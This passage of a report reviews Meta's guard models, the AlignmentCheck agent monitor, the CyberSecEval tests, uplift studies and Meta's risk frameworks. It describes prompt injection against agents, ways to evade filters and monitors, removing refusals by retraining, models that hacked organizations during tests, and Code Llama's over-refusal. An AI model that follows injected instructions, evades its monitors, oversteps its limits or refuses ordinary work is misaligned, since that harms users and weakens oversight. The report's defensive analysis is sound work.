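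Other companies have built on Llama Guard. The internet security company Cloudflare explained in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that it chose Llama Guard 3 because lists of banned words are easy to evade and ignore context. Cloudflare's customers could use the filter without installing it. Cloudflare also warned that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date. The filter can't recognize a false statement about an election's voting rules if lawmakers changed them after that date.

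### Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall

Llama Guard checks text for harmful subjects such as hate, weapons and sex, so it can miss an attack that involves none of them. For example, a web page could include an instruction for an agent to forward its user's calendar to a stranger. Meta designed Prompt Guard to detect this kind of instruction, along with jailbreaks.

Prompt Guard is much simpler. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the current version labels any text "benign" or "malicious." It needs no list of categories and no longer has the first version's separate label for injections. The larger model has 86 million parameters, less than 1% of Llama Guard 4's, and was trained on attacks in English and other languages. A 22-million-parameter version, meant for English, reduces delay and computation by up to 75%, according to Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements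 in AI privacy* (2025).

The filter can process at most 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. For longer text, Meta recommends splitting it into pieces and scanning them in parallel, but this makes a false alarm more likely. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, a harmless document split into 20 pieces has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of being flagged. An agent that reads long documents all day would often trigger false alarms.

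In April 2025 Meta combined Prompt Guard with two other checks in a package for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presented the package as a last layer of defense for agents that edit code or act on untrusted web pages and emails. Prompt Guard 2 first scans the text that reaches the agent from users and tools.

The second check, AlignmentCheck, uses a full-size language model, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare the agent's written reasoning, tool use and output with the user's original request, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*. If the agent drifts away from that request, LlamaFirewall stops it. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts to open the user's email, AlignmentCheck can detect that this is unrelated to the request, even if Prompt Guard missed the hidden instruction that caused it.

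CodeShield, the last of the three, scans the agent's code for known insecure patterns. A typical one lets an attacker run database commands through a website form. CodeShield blocks the code until the agent fixes it.

Meta's team tested the package on AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks while attackers try to hijack them through the material they read. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results for each part. Without protection, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 alone, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone, and 1.75% with both, a reduction of 90%. The agents also became somewhat less useful, completing 42.7% of their tasks with both checks running. When CodeShield flagged code, it was right 96% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how much insecure code it missed.

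On Meta's private test data, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% at 2.5%. On AgentDojo, however, AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks. It checks whether an action fits the task, so an attacker has to disguise the agent's behavior as well as the wording of the injected text. It is slower and more expensive, since a large model has to process everything the agent does. Chennabasappa and colleagues called it "still experimental," though they said Meta was using LlamaFirewall in production.

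AlignmentCheck is the only one of these filters that bears much on loss of control. Meta built it mainly to stop outside attackers, but it compares what an agent does with what its user wanted, so it could also catch an agent that strays because of its own training. The check relies on the agent's stated reasons and its steps, so an agent would be hard to catch if each of these looked harmless.

### Outside tests

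Independent measurements of Prompt Guard 2 are less consistent than Meta's. Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the maker of the Firefox browser, ran the filter on three public collections of prompts and published the results in *Prompt Guard*. The filter caught 97.3% of attacks in a collection called Gandalf, almost the same as Meta's figure. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with words that often appear in attacks. That rate is three times the one in Meta's test, though still low for prompts chosen to confuse a filter.

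The filter did badly on the third collection, from the software company deepset, where Mozilla.ai measured an F1 score of 0.235. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and it is high only if both are high. If every flag was right (*P* = 1), a score of 0.235 means that the filter caught only about 13% of the attacks. It could have caught more only if some of its flags were wrong. Some of the difference between collections may come from what each one counts as an attack. But a developer can't know which collection the next attacker's prompts will resemble, so Meta's figure of 97.5% is a poor guide to how well the filter will protect a particular product.

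Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* raises the broader concern that most guard models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, while many threats arise in the steps between, when the agent calls tools and passes data from one to another. This criticism fits Llama Guard well but applies less to LlamaFirewall, because AlignmentCheck monitors those steps.

### Filters that a developer can leave out

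With open weights, all of these tools are optional. Llama Guard is a separate program that checks what goes into and comes out of the chatbot, and the developer has to install it, pay for the computing power and decide what happens when it flags something. Someone who downloads only the chatbot's weights still has a working chatbot. In a closed release, Meta can run filters on its own servers, where users can't remove them.

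Llama Guard can help a great deal when the danger comes from users of an honest company's product, because the company wants to stop them and they can't switch the filter off. Many everyday harms are of this kind. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon can download the model, run it privately without a guard, and retrain it to remove its refusals. Voluntary filters don't affect people like this, who are the main source of catastrophic risk from open weights.

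Attackers can also download the filters and test thousands of prompts on their own computers until one passes, without the company they plan to attack seeing the failed attempts. Meta argues that openness helps defenders more, since they can inspect the tools, adapt them and share improvements. Sahana Chennabasappa, who led the LlamaFirewall work, told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with any AI system, open or closed, that lets developers add security measures. The argument is sound for small developers, because many of them would have no filter without a free one.

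Any company that publishes its model weights gives up the power to require users to run a filter, whatever its leaders believe about catastrophic risk. The skepticism of Meta's leaders matters more for the earlier decision to publish the weights.

### Whether Meta still maintains the tools

Meta has kept the tools available, but there is little sign that it is still developing them. In June 2026 Meta still kept the Purple Llama code active on the hosting site GitHub, although it had archived the code for Llama 3 and Code Llama. In August 2026 its developer website still offered Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 next to the new Muse models, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* offered Llama Guard 4 to that company's customers. Both filters were by then 16 months old. Age matters more for a filter like Prompt Guard than for most software, because it was trained on known attacks and people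 keep inventing new ones.

The move to closed models explains only part of this, because Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) noted that it was Meta's first open release since Llama 4. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* "strongly" recommends that developers add guardrails but does not mention Llama Guard or any other specific filter, and Meta released no new guard model with it. The document also refers to tests of Muse Glimmer with input and output filters but does not name them, so a developer can't rebuild the protected system Meta tested from the document.

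Muse Glimmer could benefit from these filters. In a test called Siren AgentDojo, 28.4% of attacks on it succeeded, a slightly higher rate than for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 and a lower rate than for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that the more advanced Muse Wonder stayed closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received additional safety training because open weights need extra care. The announcement does not name a filter. It advertises that the model can run at home on two Apple desktop computers, where only the owner would decide whether to use a filter.

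Meta now seems to rely more on safety training in its open models than on separate filters. A developer who installs no filter still gets a model that refuses many dangerous requests. But this training does not replace a filter for agents, which can follow hidden instructions that don't look like anything the model should refuse.

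## Testing the Llama models and releasing their weights

Meta can change a product or replace a filter after launch, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The tests it runs before release are therefore its last chance to find a danger while it can still withhold the weights. Its most extensive public tests are the computer security tests in CyberSecEval, which it released with Purple Llama. Meta has since released three larger versions of CyberSecEval.

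### CyberSecEval

The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), measured how often a model writes insecure code and how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack. To test for insecure code, the researchers searched open-source programs for known kinds of flaw. They gave a model the ten lines before each flaw to continue, or described the code in words and asked for it. An automatic detector checked the results. On average, it flagged 30% of the responses from seven Meta and OpenAI models as insecure, and the rate was higher for models that were better at programming. Of the detector's flags, 96% were correct, but it caught only 79% of the flaws, so the true rate was probably nearer 0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79, or 36%.

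The same models complied with 53% of requests for help with an attack. This figure is less informative for a model with open weights than for a closed one, because an attacker who has the weights can alter the model Meta ships. The insecure-code figure is more useful, since the victim is an honest programmer who trusts the model and has no reason to alter it.

CyberSecEval 2, from April 2024, added tests of prompt injection. In a typical test, the developer's instructions tell a model to keep a password secret, and the text that follows is written to make the model reveal it. Between 26% and 41% of these attacks worked, depending on the model. Other new tests measured whether models would misuse a tool for running code and whether they could exploit flaws in small programs written for the purpose. Meta also began to count false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless question because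 it sounds dangerous. Code Llama 70B helped with attacks least often, which by itself would have made it look like the safest model, but it also refused about 70% of the harmless questions, while the other models refused fewer than 15%.

Scores on Meta's exploitation test can depend heavily on how the tester runs it. In June 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown software flaws, reported in *Project Naptime* that it had given GPT-4 Turbo a debugger, a code browser and several attempts at each problem. The model's score rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00 on one group of tasks, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group, though the model itself was no more capable than before. Meta's test had measured what the model could do with almost no tools, and anyone who downloads open weights can add tools later.

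The third version appeared in the summer of 2024, together with Llama 3.1, and tested offensive skills more extensively. In *CyberSecEval 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had models try to trick a simulated victim with personal emails. A second model rated 24% of attempts by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as successful, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The researchers also had both models run a simulated ransomware attack without human help. The models could map the network and find open services, but they never broke in. That result was reassuring in 2024, but it doesn't show what Muse Spark 1.1 could do, and that model broke into a real organization's systems two years later.

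With the fourth version, in April 2025, Meta turned to defense. AutoPatchBench contains 136 flaws in real C and C++ programs, which other software found by feeding the programs random input until they crashed. A model has to write a repair. The test first checks that the program builds and that the original input no longer crashes it. It then feeds in more random input and compares the repaired program's behavior with that of a version a person fixed. These later checks matter because a model can stop a crash by making the program quit early, which leaves software that no longer works. In Meta's trial, many repairs that stopped the crash failed the later checks.

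Meta built CyberSOCEval, a test named after the security operations centers where analysts watch for intrusions, with the security company CrowdStrike. One part gives a model a record of what a piece of malware did and asks multiple-choice questions about it, and the other does the same with reports on hacking groups. Models from 2025 answered roughly 15% to 28% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the questions about hacking groups. Random guessing would have scored far lower, because a question could have several right answers and a model had to pick exactly the right set.

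These two tests fit Meta's argument that open models help defenders, since they let a defender see which model is worth using. But they don't measure whether a given model helps defenders more than attackers. To measure that, Meta would have to give both sides the same model and compare how much each gains.

### The uplift studies of 2024

Meta ran two uplift studies before it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with access to a model than with existing tools. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes both studies.

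For the hacking study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each person first attacked a practice system using the internet but no language model, then attacked a different system of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and experts 6% fewer, according to Wan and colleagues. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meta concluded that the model gave no significant advantage over the internet alone.

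"Insignificant" here means that chance could explain the difference, not that the difference is zero. A study of 31 people who each take part under both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8/√31, or about 0.5, standard deviations of the change in people's scores, and would often miss a smaller one. A 22% gain among beginners would matter if it were real, but this study could neither confirm it nor rule it out. Everyone also used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have raised or lowered the second score. Meta could have had half the volunteers use the model first to balance out these effects.

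In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. A separate control group could use the internet, while the other teams could also use Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success, discussed their disagreements in a structured process, and combined the scores for each stage into one. They found no significant uplift, either overall or when they analyzed the two models and the two kinds of weapon separately. Meta judged the risk from release to be low.

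Meta gave the model good tools and compared it with a realistic alternative, which made this one of the more careful studies of its time. Meta reported that a preliminary study confirmed the sample was large enough, but it didn't disclose how many teams took part, so readers can't calculate how small an effect the study could have detected. With 20 teams in each condition, for example, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

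Combining the stages into one score can also hide an increase in risk. Suppose an attack has four stages and a team has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the stages are independent, the team's chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A model that raises each chance to 60% changes the scores only modestly but roughly doubles the overall chance, to 0.6⁴, or about 13%. And a study of this kind measures the average volunteer, while the people who matter most for catastrophic risk are the few with unusual skill and determination.

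Both results are history now. They supported the release of one model, whose abilities today's models far exceed.

### What Meta disclosed about each Llama

The uplift studies were also the most detailed evidence on catastrophic risk that Meta published for any Llama model. Meta said less about this risk both the year before and the year after.

| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
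|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Long research paper | Long research paper | Model card and announcement |
| Red-teaming | More than 350 people, with a measure of progress | Methods and findings by type of attack | Methods, without detailed findings |
| Cyberattacks | Brief mention | CyberSecEval 3 scores and the 62-person study | A conclusion without scores |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Findings "marginal" and mitigated | Study with a control group | A method without a stated result |

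The Llama 2 paper by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) discussed safety at length, focusing mostly on harmful answers to ordinary users. Meta's red team included specialists in election fraud, civil rights and cybersecurity. For the smallest model, the number of successful attack prompts a tester could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta said it left some toxic text in the training data because a model that has seen hate speech can learn to detect it.

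Meta did not publish a comparable paper for Llama 4. The model card says that staff worked out which abilities a catastrophic cyberattack would require, then tested whether Llama 4 and similar models had them. It concludes that the models would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes, but it gives no scores and does not describe the tasks. The card also describes the purpose of the chemical and biological weapons tests but omits the result. The announcement did report that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

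Meta may have tested Llama 4 more than its predecessors. It had published its first safety framework two months earlier, and the language about catastrophic outcomes comes from that framework. But outsiders could check less of the testing, and they had nothing like the 2024 study designs to criticize. LeCun's views can't easily explain this change, since they were the same in all three years. The Llama 4 release was hurried and went badly, which is at least as likely a reason.

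### Why releasing weights is a separate decision

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how releasing a model's weights limits the developer's control over it. Copies spread and nobody can recall them. People run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they are used. Users can also retrain the model, which can remove its refusals.

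Before a closed release, a company therefore needs to know how dangerous the model is with its protections working and how quickly staff would notice if they failed. Before an open release, it needs to know how dangerous the model would be without those protections, and how dangerous it might become over the next few years as people build better tools around it. Project Zero's result shows how much such tools can matter.

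On February 24, 2023, Meta announced the first LLaMA models, which had up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to people it approved for noncommercial research. About a week later, someone posted a public download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They said Meta should have expected the model to spread and had apparently done little to assess the consequences. For example, they said OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a message in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA would write it. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before release and what it was doing about misuse.

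The leak caused no known catastrophe, and researchers used the weights to build and study many new models. Defenders of openness reasonably cite this record, but it is little evidence of whether a strong model would be harmless, because LLaMA was weak by later standards. Meta responded to the episode by opening up further. In July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, it released Llama 2 to nearly everyone, including for commercial use.

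The license for Llama 2 banned military uses, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The team had retrained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta called the use unauthorized and said that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. Within days, Meta gave US national security agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

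Meta was probably right that ChatBIT added little to China's military strength. But Meta had no practical way to enforce its license against a foreign army, and it learned of the tool from other people's research. The argument about China has since become weaker in one respect, because a Chinese military laboratory no longer needs an American model. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without the open models Meta and the startup Reflection had just announced, Chinese companies would have held more than 20 places ahead of the best Western open model in October 2026.

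### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024 and 2025

Zuckerberg made his fullest early case for releasing the weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals once enough people were improving it. Developers, he wrote, want to retrain models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its terms. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. It could also afford to give Llama away, because selling access to models wasn't its business.

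On safety, he separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. An AI system does unintentional harm when it gives bad medical advice or, in the most extreme case, escapes control. He thought open models should be safer in this respect because many people can examine them. Someone who uses a model to attack others does intentional harm. He argued that governments and large institutions can keep lone attackers in check because they have far more computing power, as long as both sides have models of the same generation. He also doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, since spies could steal weights that fit on a small portable drive.

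The argument about computing power works best for spam, fraud and many kinds of hacking, where a defender can run more checks than an attacker can launch attacks. It is weaker where an attacker needs to succeed only once. If someone releases a dangerous pathogen, a government with a thousand times the computing power still has to make and distribute a vaccine, which takes months. The claim about theft is plausible, but it is a better argument for guarding weights well than for publishing them.

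Zuckerberg never promised to release every model openly. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not openly release a model if its abilities changed in kind and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. His July 2025 letter on superintelligence repeated this condition more prominently, warning of the need to be careful about open releases. By then he thought superintelligence was closer, and Meta's business had changed. The company had just spent billions on a new laboratory and would soon want to sell access to what the laboratory built.

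### Balance of power as the foundation of safety

*The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on August 10, 2026, turned the 2024 argument about attackers and defenders into a general theory of safety. Zuckerberg wrote that other laboratories hope to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, and that this can't succeed because people want incompatible things. In his view, a system that put some people's values first would fail everyone else. He would instead give everyone superintelligence, so that people and institutions check one another.

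He illustrated this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he said, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into nearly anything, but if everyone had one, every organization could find and fix its own flaws. As evidence, he noted that Hugging Face had used widely available open models to patch its systems after that summer's attack.

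Zuckerberg was less sure about biological attacks. He wrote that history offers little guidance on how likely they are, and that people have long been able to make harmful compounds but have seldom done so. He said Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples appear, and he would put more effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. These measures are sensible whatever Meta does with its models. But waiting for examples is a poor rule for open weights, because by then the model that made the harm possible is on thousands of computers.

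Zuckerberg also discussed loss of control in the essay. He wanted several laboratories to build many agents with different goals so that no single system could dominate. He said the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also argued that people will trust agents with their private affairs only if the agents serve their interests. If billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, he reasoned, Meta and others will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

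That last inference is the weakest step in the essay. Widespread use shows that people are satisfied with what they can see, but an agent could behave well on ordinary errands and badly in rare, high-stakes situations, or pursue an aim its user can't notice. Competition between agents also protects people only if the agents fail in different ways. If hundreds of millions of agents run on the same model, they all share its flaws. Having several laboratories with different values, as Zuckerberg wants, would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with a mistake that all the laboratories make.

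Zuckerberg's plan for keeping people in charge of self-improving AI raises a further difficulty. He proposed that people direct the large majority of the world's computing power and leave only a smaller part to self-improvement. But he also suggested that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. If the system uses a share *s* of computing power and is *m* times as efficient, it has more effective power than everyone else combined when *sm* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *m*). For *m* = 100, that threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. A majority for people is therefore not enough unless the efficiency gains quickly reach everyone else too. Zuckerberg may expect this, since he also wrote that companies copy innovations within months and that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time. But then safety depends on how fast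 the improvements spread, which Meta can't guarantee.

Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This would be a real improvement, because the April framework had given the board no such role. But its value depends on whether directors who owe their seats to Zuckerberg's voting majority would ever refuse him.

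### The critics and the defenders

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, written by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg had treated AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the question is whether anyone can control the systems. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently hacked people and organizations during routine tests. The columnist argued that if experienced developers can't contain a model during a test, giving it to more people faster will not help. The columnist also noted that Zuckerberg's essay has no plan for irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

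Zuckerberg's proposals would also benefit Meta. Platformer pointed to faster construction of data centers, looser limits on training data and legal protection for distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of another company's model. The proposals could still be right, but Meta's interest in them is a reason to examine them more closely. Dawn Song, whom Meta had hired two months earlier and who was by then a vice president of AI research, evidently had doubts about the pace of AI development. She and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies had signed a statement calling on the US government to develop a framework for slowing it.

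In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. He asked why Meta thought it or anyone could control something far smarter and faster, given that Meta's own model had just hacked another company. He also called for governments to arrange a pause.

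This objection applies to closed models as much as open ones, because a company can lose control of a system on its own servers. Open weights add the problem that nobody can shut down every copy. However, Zuckerberg's critics have not fully answered his worry about the concentration of AI power. A closed laboratory that makes a mistake or abuses its position may have no rival strong enough to stop it, and Platformer itself called that concentration terrifying.

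A narrower and better defense of open weights than Zuckerberg's is that outsiders can examine a model they hold in ways that a company's online service doesn't allow, and can publish what they find without the company's permission. Because Meta had published its Prompt Guard filter, Mozilla.ai could show that it missed most attacks in one collection. Casper and colleagues also count openness to research and testing as an advantage of open-weight models. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who doesn't much like Zuckerberg, told AP that shared access to open AI is important for protecting voting systems and public benefits from hackers. He added that if everyone used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit.

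Outside scrutiny is a strong reason to release the weights of models whose worst failures people can repair. But if a model could contribute to a catastrophe, scrutiny after release comes late. A researcher who finds the danger a month after release can warn everyone, but the people who want to exploit it will already have the weights and will read the warning too. Meta could get part of the benefit by giving outside researchers the weights under controlled conditions before publishing them.

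### From open Llama to closed Muse and partly back

Meta had stopped releasing its best models openly before Zuckerberg published his essay. At the launch of Muse Spark in April, he said that the Muse family would still include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The move away from open releases worried developers who had built on Llama. *Life After Llama* linked the new strategy to Meta's wish to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for business customers.

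Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explained that Meta distilled the model from its larger Muse models and licensed it under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive licenses in common use. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists safety training on chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. No Llama release had included safety training under the heading of loss of control.

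When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October it instead released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed. The extra training seems to have reduced general ability only slightly, since Lambert put the loss at one point on the Artificial Analysis index. He ranked the model behind the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been out for two to three months.

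That ranking gives Meta a reasonable argument that releasing a weaker model adds little risk, because attackers can already download a stronger one. But every developer can make the same argument about the others' models, and the level of ability anyone can download then rises without any company having decided that the level is safe. Lambert also observed that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same quality, so Muse Spark Open may reach people who would not have used Kimi K3.

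The license does little for safety and would not deter someone planning an attack. Companies that use the model in a product and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and everyone has to accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

As of December 2026, Meta offers the weights of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page also lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 among its models. Muse Wonder, Meta's most advanced model, is closed. Wang explained in October that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models, for both safety and capability reasons, but would keep releasing good ones over time (reported in Chinese by Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026)).

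Wang did not say how much each reason mattered. The commercial one seems to have mattered a lot, because Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable." A company gives up such a lead when it publishes its best weights. In 2024 he had argued that Meta could bear that loss, but by 2026 Meta was selling access to its models. The policy also does not follow easily from his theory of power. Closed products can put superintelligence in everyone's hands, but Meta can still withdraw it, and he warned in the essay against leaving that kind of power with a few companies.

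Holding back the newest model has a safety benefit, whatever the motive. While a model is closed, Meta can see how people misuse it and correct its training before releasing the weights. Muse Spark 1.2 went through such a period, but no Llama model did. For the open version, Meta reported strong safeguards in every category of risk it measured and said the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon," so people could download the weights before outside experts could read the full report.

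## The risk thresholds of 2025 and their revision in 2026

The thresholds Meta applied to Muse Spark Open were six months old. In its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework of February 3, 2025, Meta had promised to stop developing the most dangerous models and to keep the next most dangerous ones from the public. On April 7, 2026, it replaced this with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which lets Meta go ahead with both kinds of model once safeguards have reduced the risk. The new framework is looser in this respect but stricter in others, because it covers more dangers and counts more models as dangerous.

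### How the 2025 framework worked

Meta staff first listed the catastrophic outcomes the company wanted to prevent. For each outcome, they wrote threat scenarios describing how a model could help cause it. They then identified the "enabling capabilities" a model would need for each scenario and tested the model for them. The results determined the model's risk level, which determined what Meta had to do.

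One outcome Meta wanted to prevent was a model finding and exploiting zero-days in popular programs before anyone could fix them. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In the threat scenario, the model finds flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find, and does so either quickly or for much less than such work costs on the black market. The enabling capability was reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs. If a model showed this ability, Meta would run further tests to see whether it could carry out the scenario.

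Meta listed six outcomes in 2025 and kept all of them in 2026, with some changes.

| Outcome | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | A model breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help | A model makes it much easier or cheaper to mount an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 2 | A model finds and exploits zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them | A model does this and causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
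| Cyber 3 | Long-running scams cause widespread economic damage | Long-running scams or extortion cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Chemical and biological 1 | People with low or moderate skill obtain known medium-impact weapons | Unchanged |
| Chemical and biological 2 | Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons comparable to known ones | Extended to chemical weapons |
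| Chemical and biological 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | Unchanged |

In 2025, the first cyber outcome required a target that was fully patched and protected by the best available security. The 2026 version requires only the security typical of that kind of target. The change matters because many real organizations fall well short of the best security.

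Meta argued for basing thresholds on outcomes rather than capabilities because outcomes change less over time. It also didn't want to call a model dangerous just because it had a particular skill. Expert knowledge of biology, for example, helps far more doctors than terrorists. This reasoning is sensible, but the method works only if the people writing the scenarios think of the right ones.

The framework had three risk levels. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development and limit access to a few experts. A model was "high" if it gave significant uplift toward a scenario without making it possible. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a core research team while trying to reduce the risk to moderate. A "moderate" model gave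 no significant uplift, so Meta could release it.

Meta could also lower a critical rating without changing the model. If staff found that an obstacle still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe, Meta would add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and test again, and the model could drop to the high level. Such an obstacle can be real. For example, a pathogen design is of little use to someone who can't grow the pathogen. But another tool may remove the obstacle a year after Meta has released the weights.

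The 2025 framework contained no numerical thresholds. Meta wrote that the science of testing was too immature to measure uplift definitively, and it left the judgment to experts and senior managers.

### The missing version 1.1

Meta also issued a version 1.1, but its date and changes are unclear. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates its copy of version 1.1 February 3, 2025, the same day as the original, and in that text Meta still called the framework its "first iteration". The copy of Meta's launch announcement in Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI* also has a second date, July 14, 2025, but that may only mark an edit to the web page. The change log in the 2026 framework lists the "initial version" and then version 2.0, with no entry for version 1.1.

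Any changes to the main thresholds were probably small. Version 1.1 still contains several phrases that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules for AI companies, criticized in the week of the framework's launch. Meta could still have recorded the revision in a line, as Anthropic did for a similar document. The change log for that document, reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026), gives a date and a summary for versions 1.1 and 1.2, although those versions were no longer on Anthropic's portal when the study's researchers collected the documents.

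### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The main test in Meta's 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an outcome, meaning it was "an essential controlling factor." A model was critical only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In 2026 Meta changed the main test to "substantially contribute," which requires a model to be only "a material factor."

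Suppose a group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools and a 5% chance with a new model. On a strict reading, the model does not uniquely enable the attack, because the group might have succeeded without it. But it is plainly a material factor, since it makes the attack five times as likely.

The old wording was also a problem when several companies had similar models. If either of two models could make an attack possible, the attack could still happen without the other, so each company could say that its own model was not unique. The Center for AI Policy asked in 2025 whether Meta would reason this way, and the framework did not settle the question.

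Both versions of Meta's risk thresholds cover only "net new" harm, meaning harm that people can't already do at the same scale or cost. In 2025 Meta compared a model with all "existing tools and resources," which could include a competitor's chatbot, so a dangerous model could look harmless if a competitor's was equally dangerous. In 2026 Meta partly closed this gap by adding "without access to general-purpose AI." However, its definition of an uplift study still lets the control group use existing AI models. If those models are already dangerous, such a study could find little uplift from an equally dangerous new one.

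The new test changed the high level less than Meta's change log suggests. A model already counted as high in 2025 if it gave significant uplift, which is close to substantially contributing. The change is larger at the critical level, as this comparison shows.

| Level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
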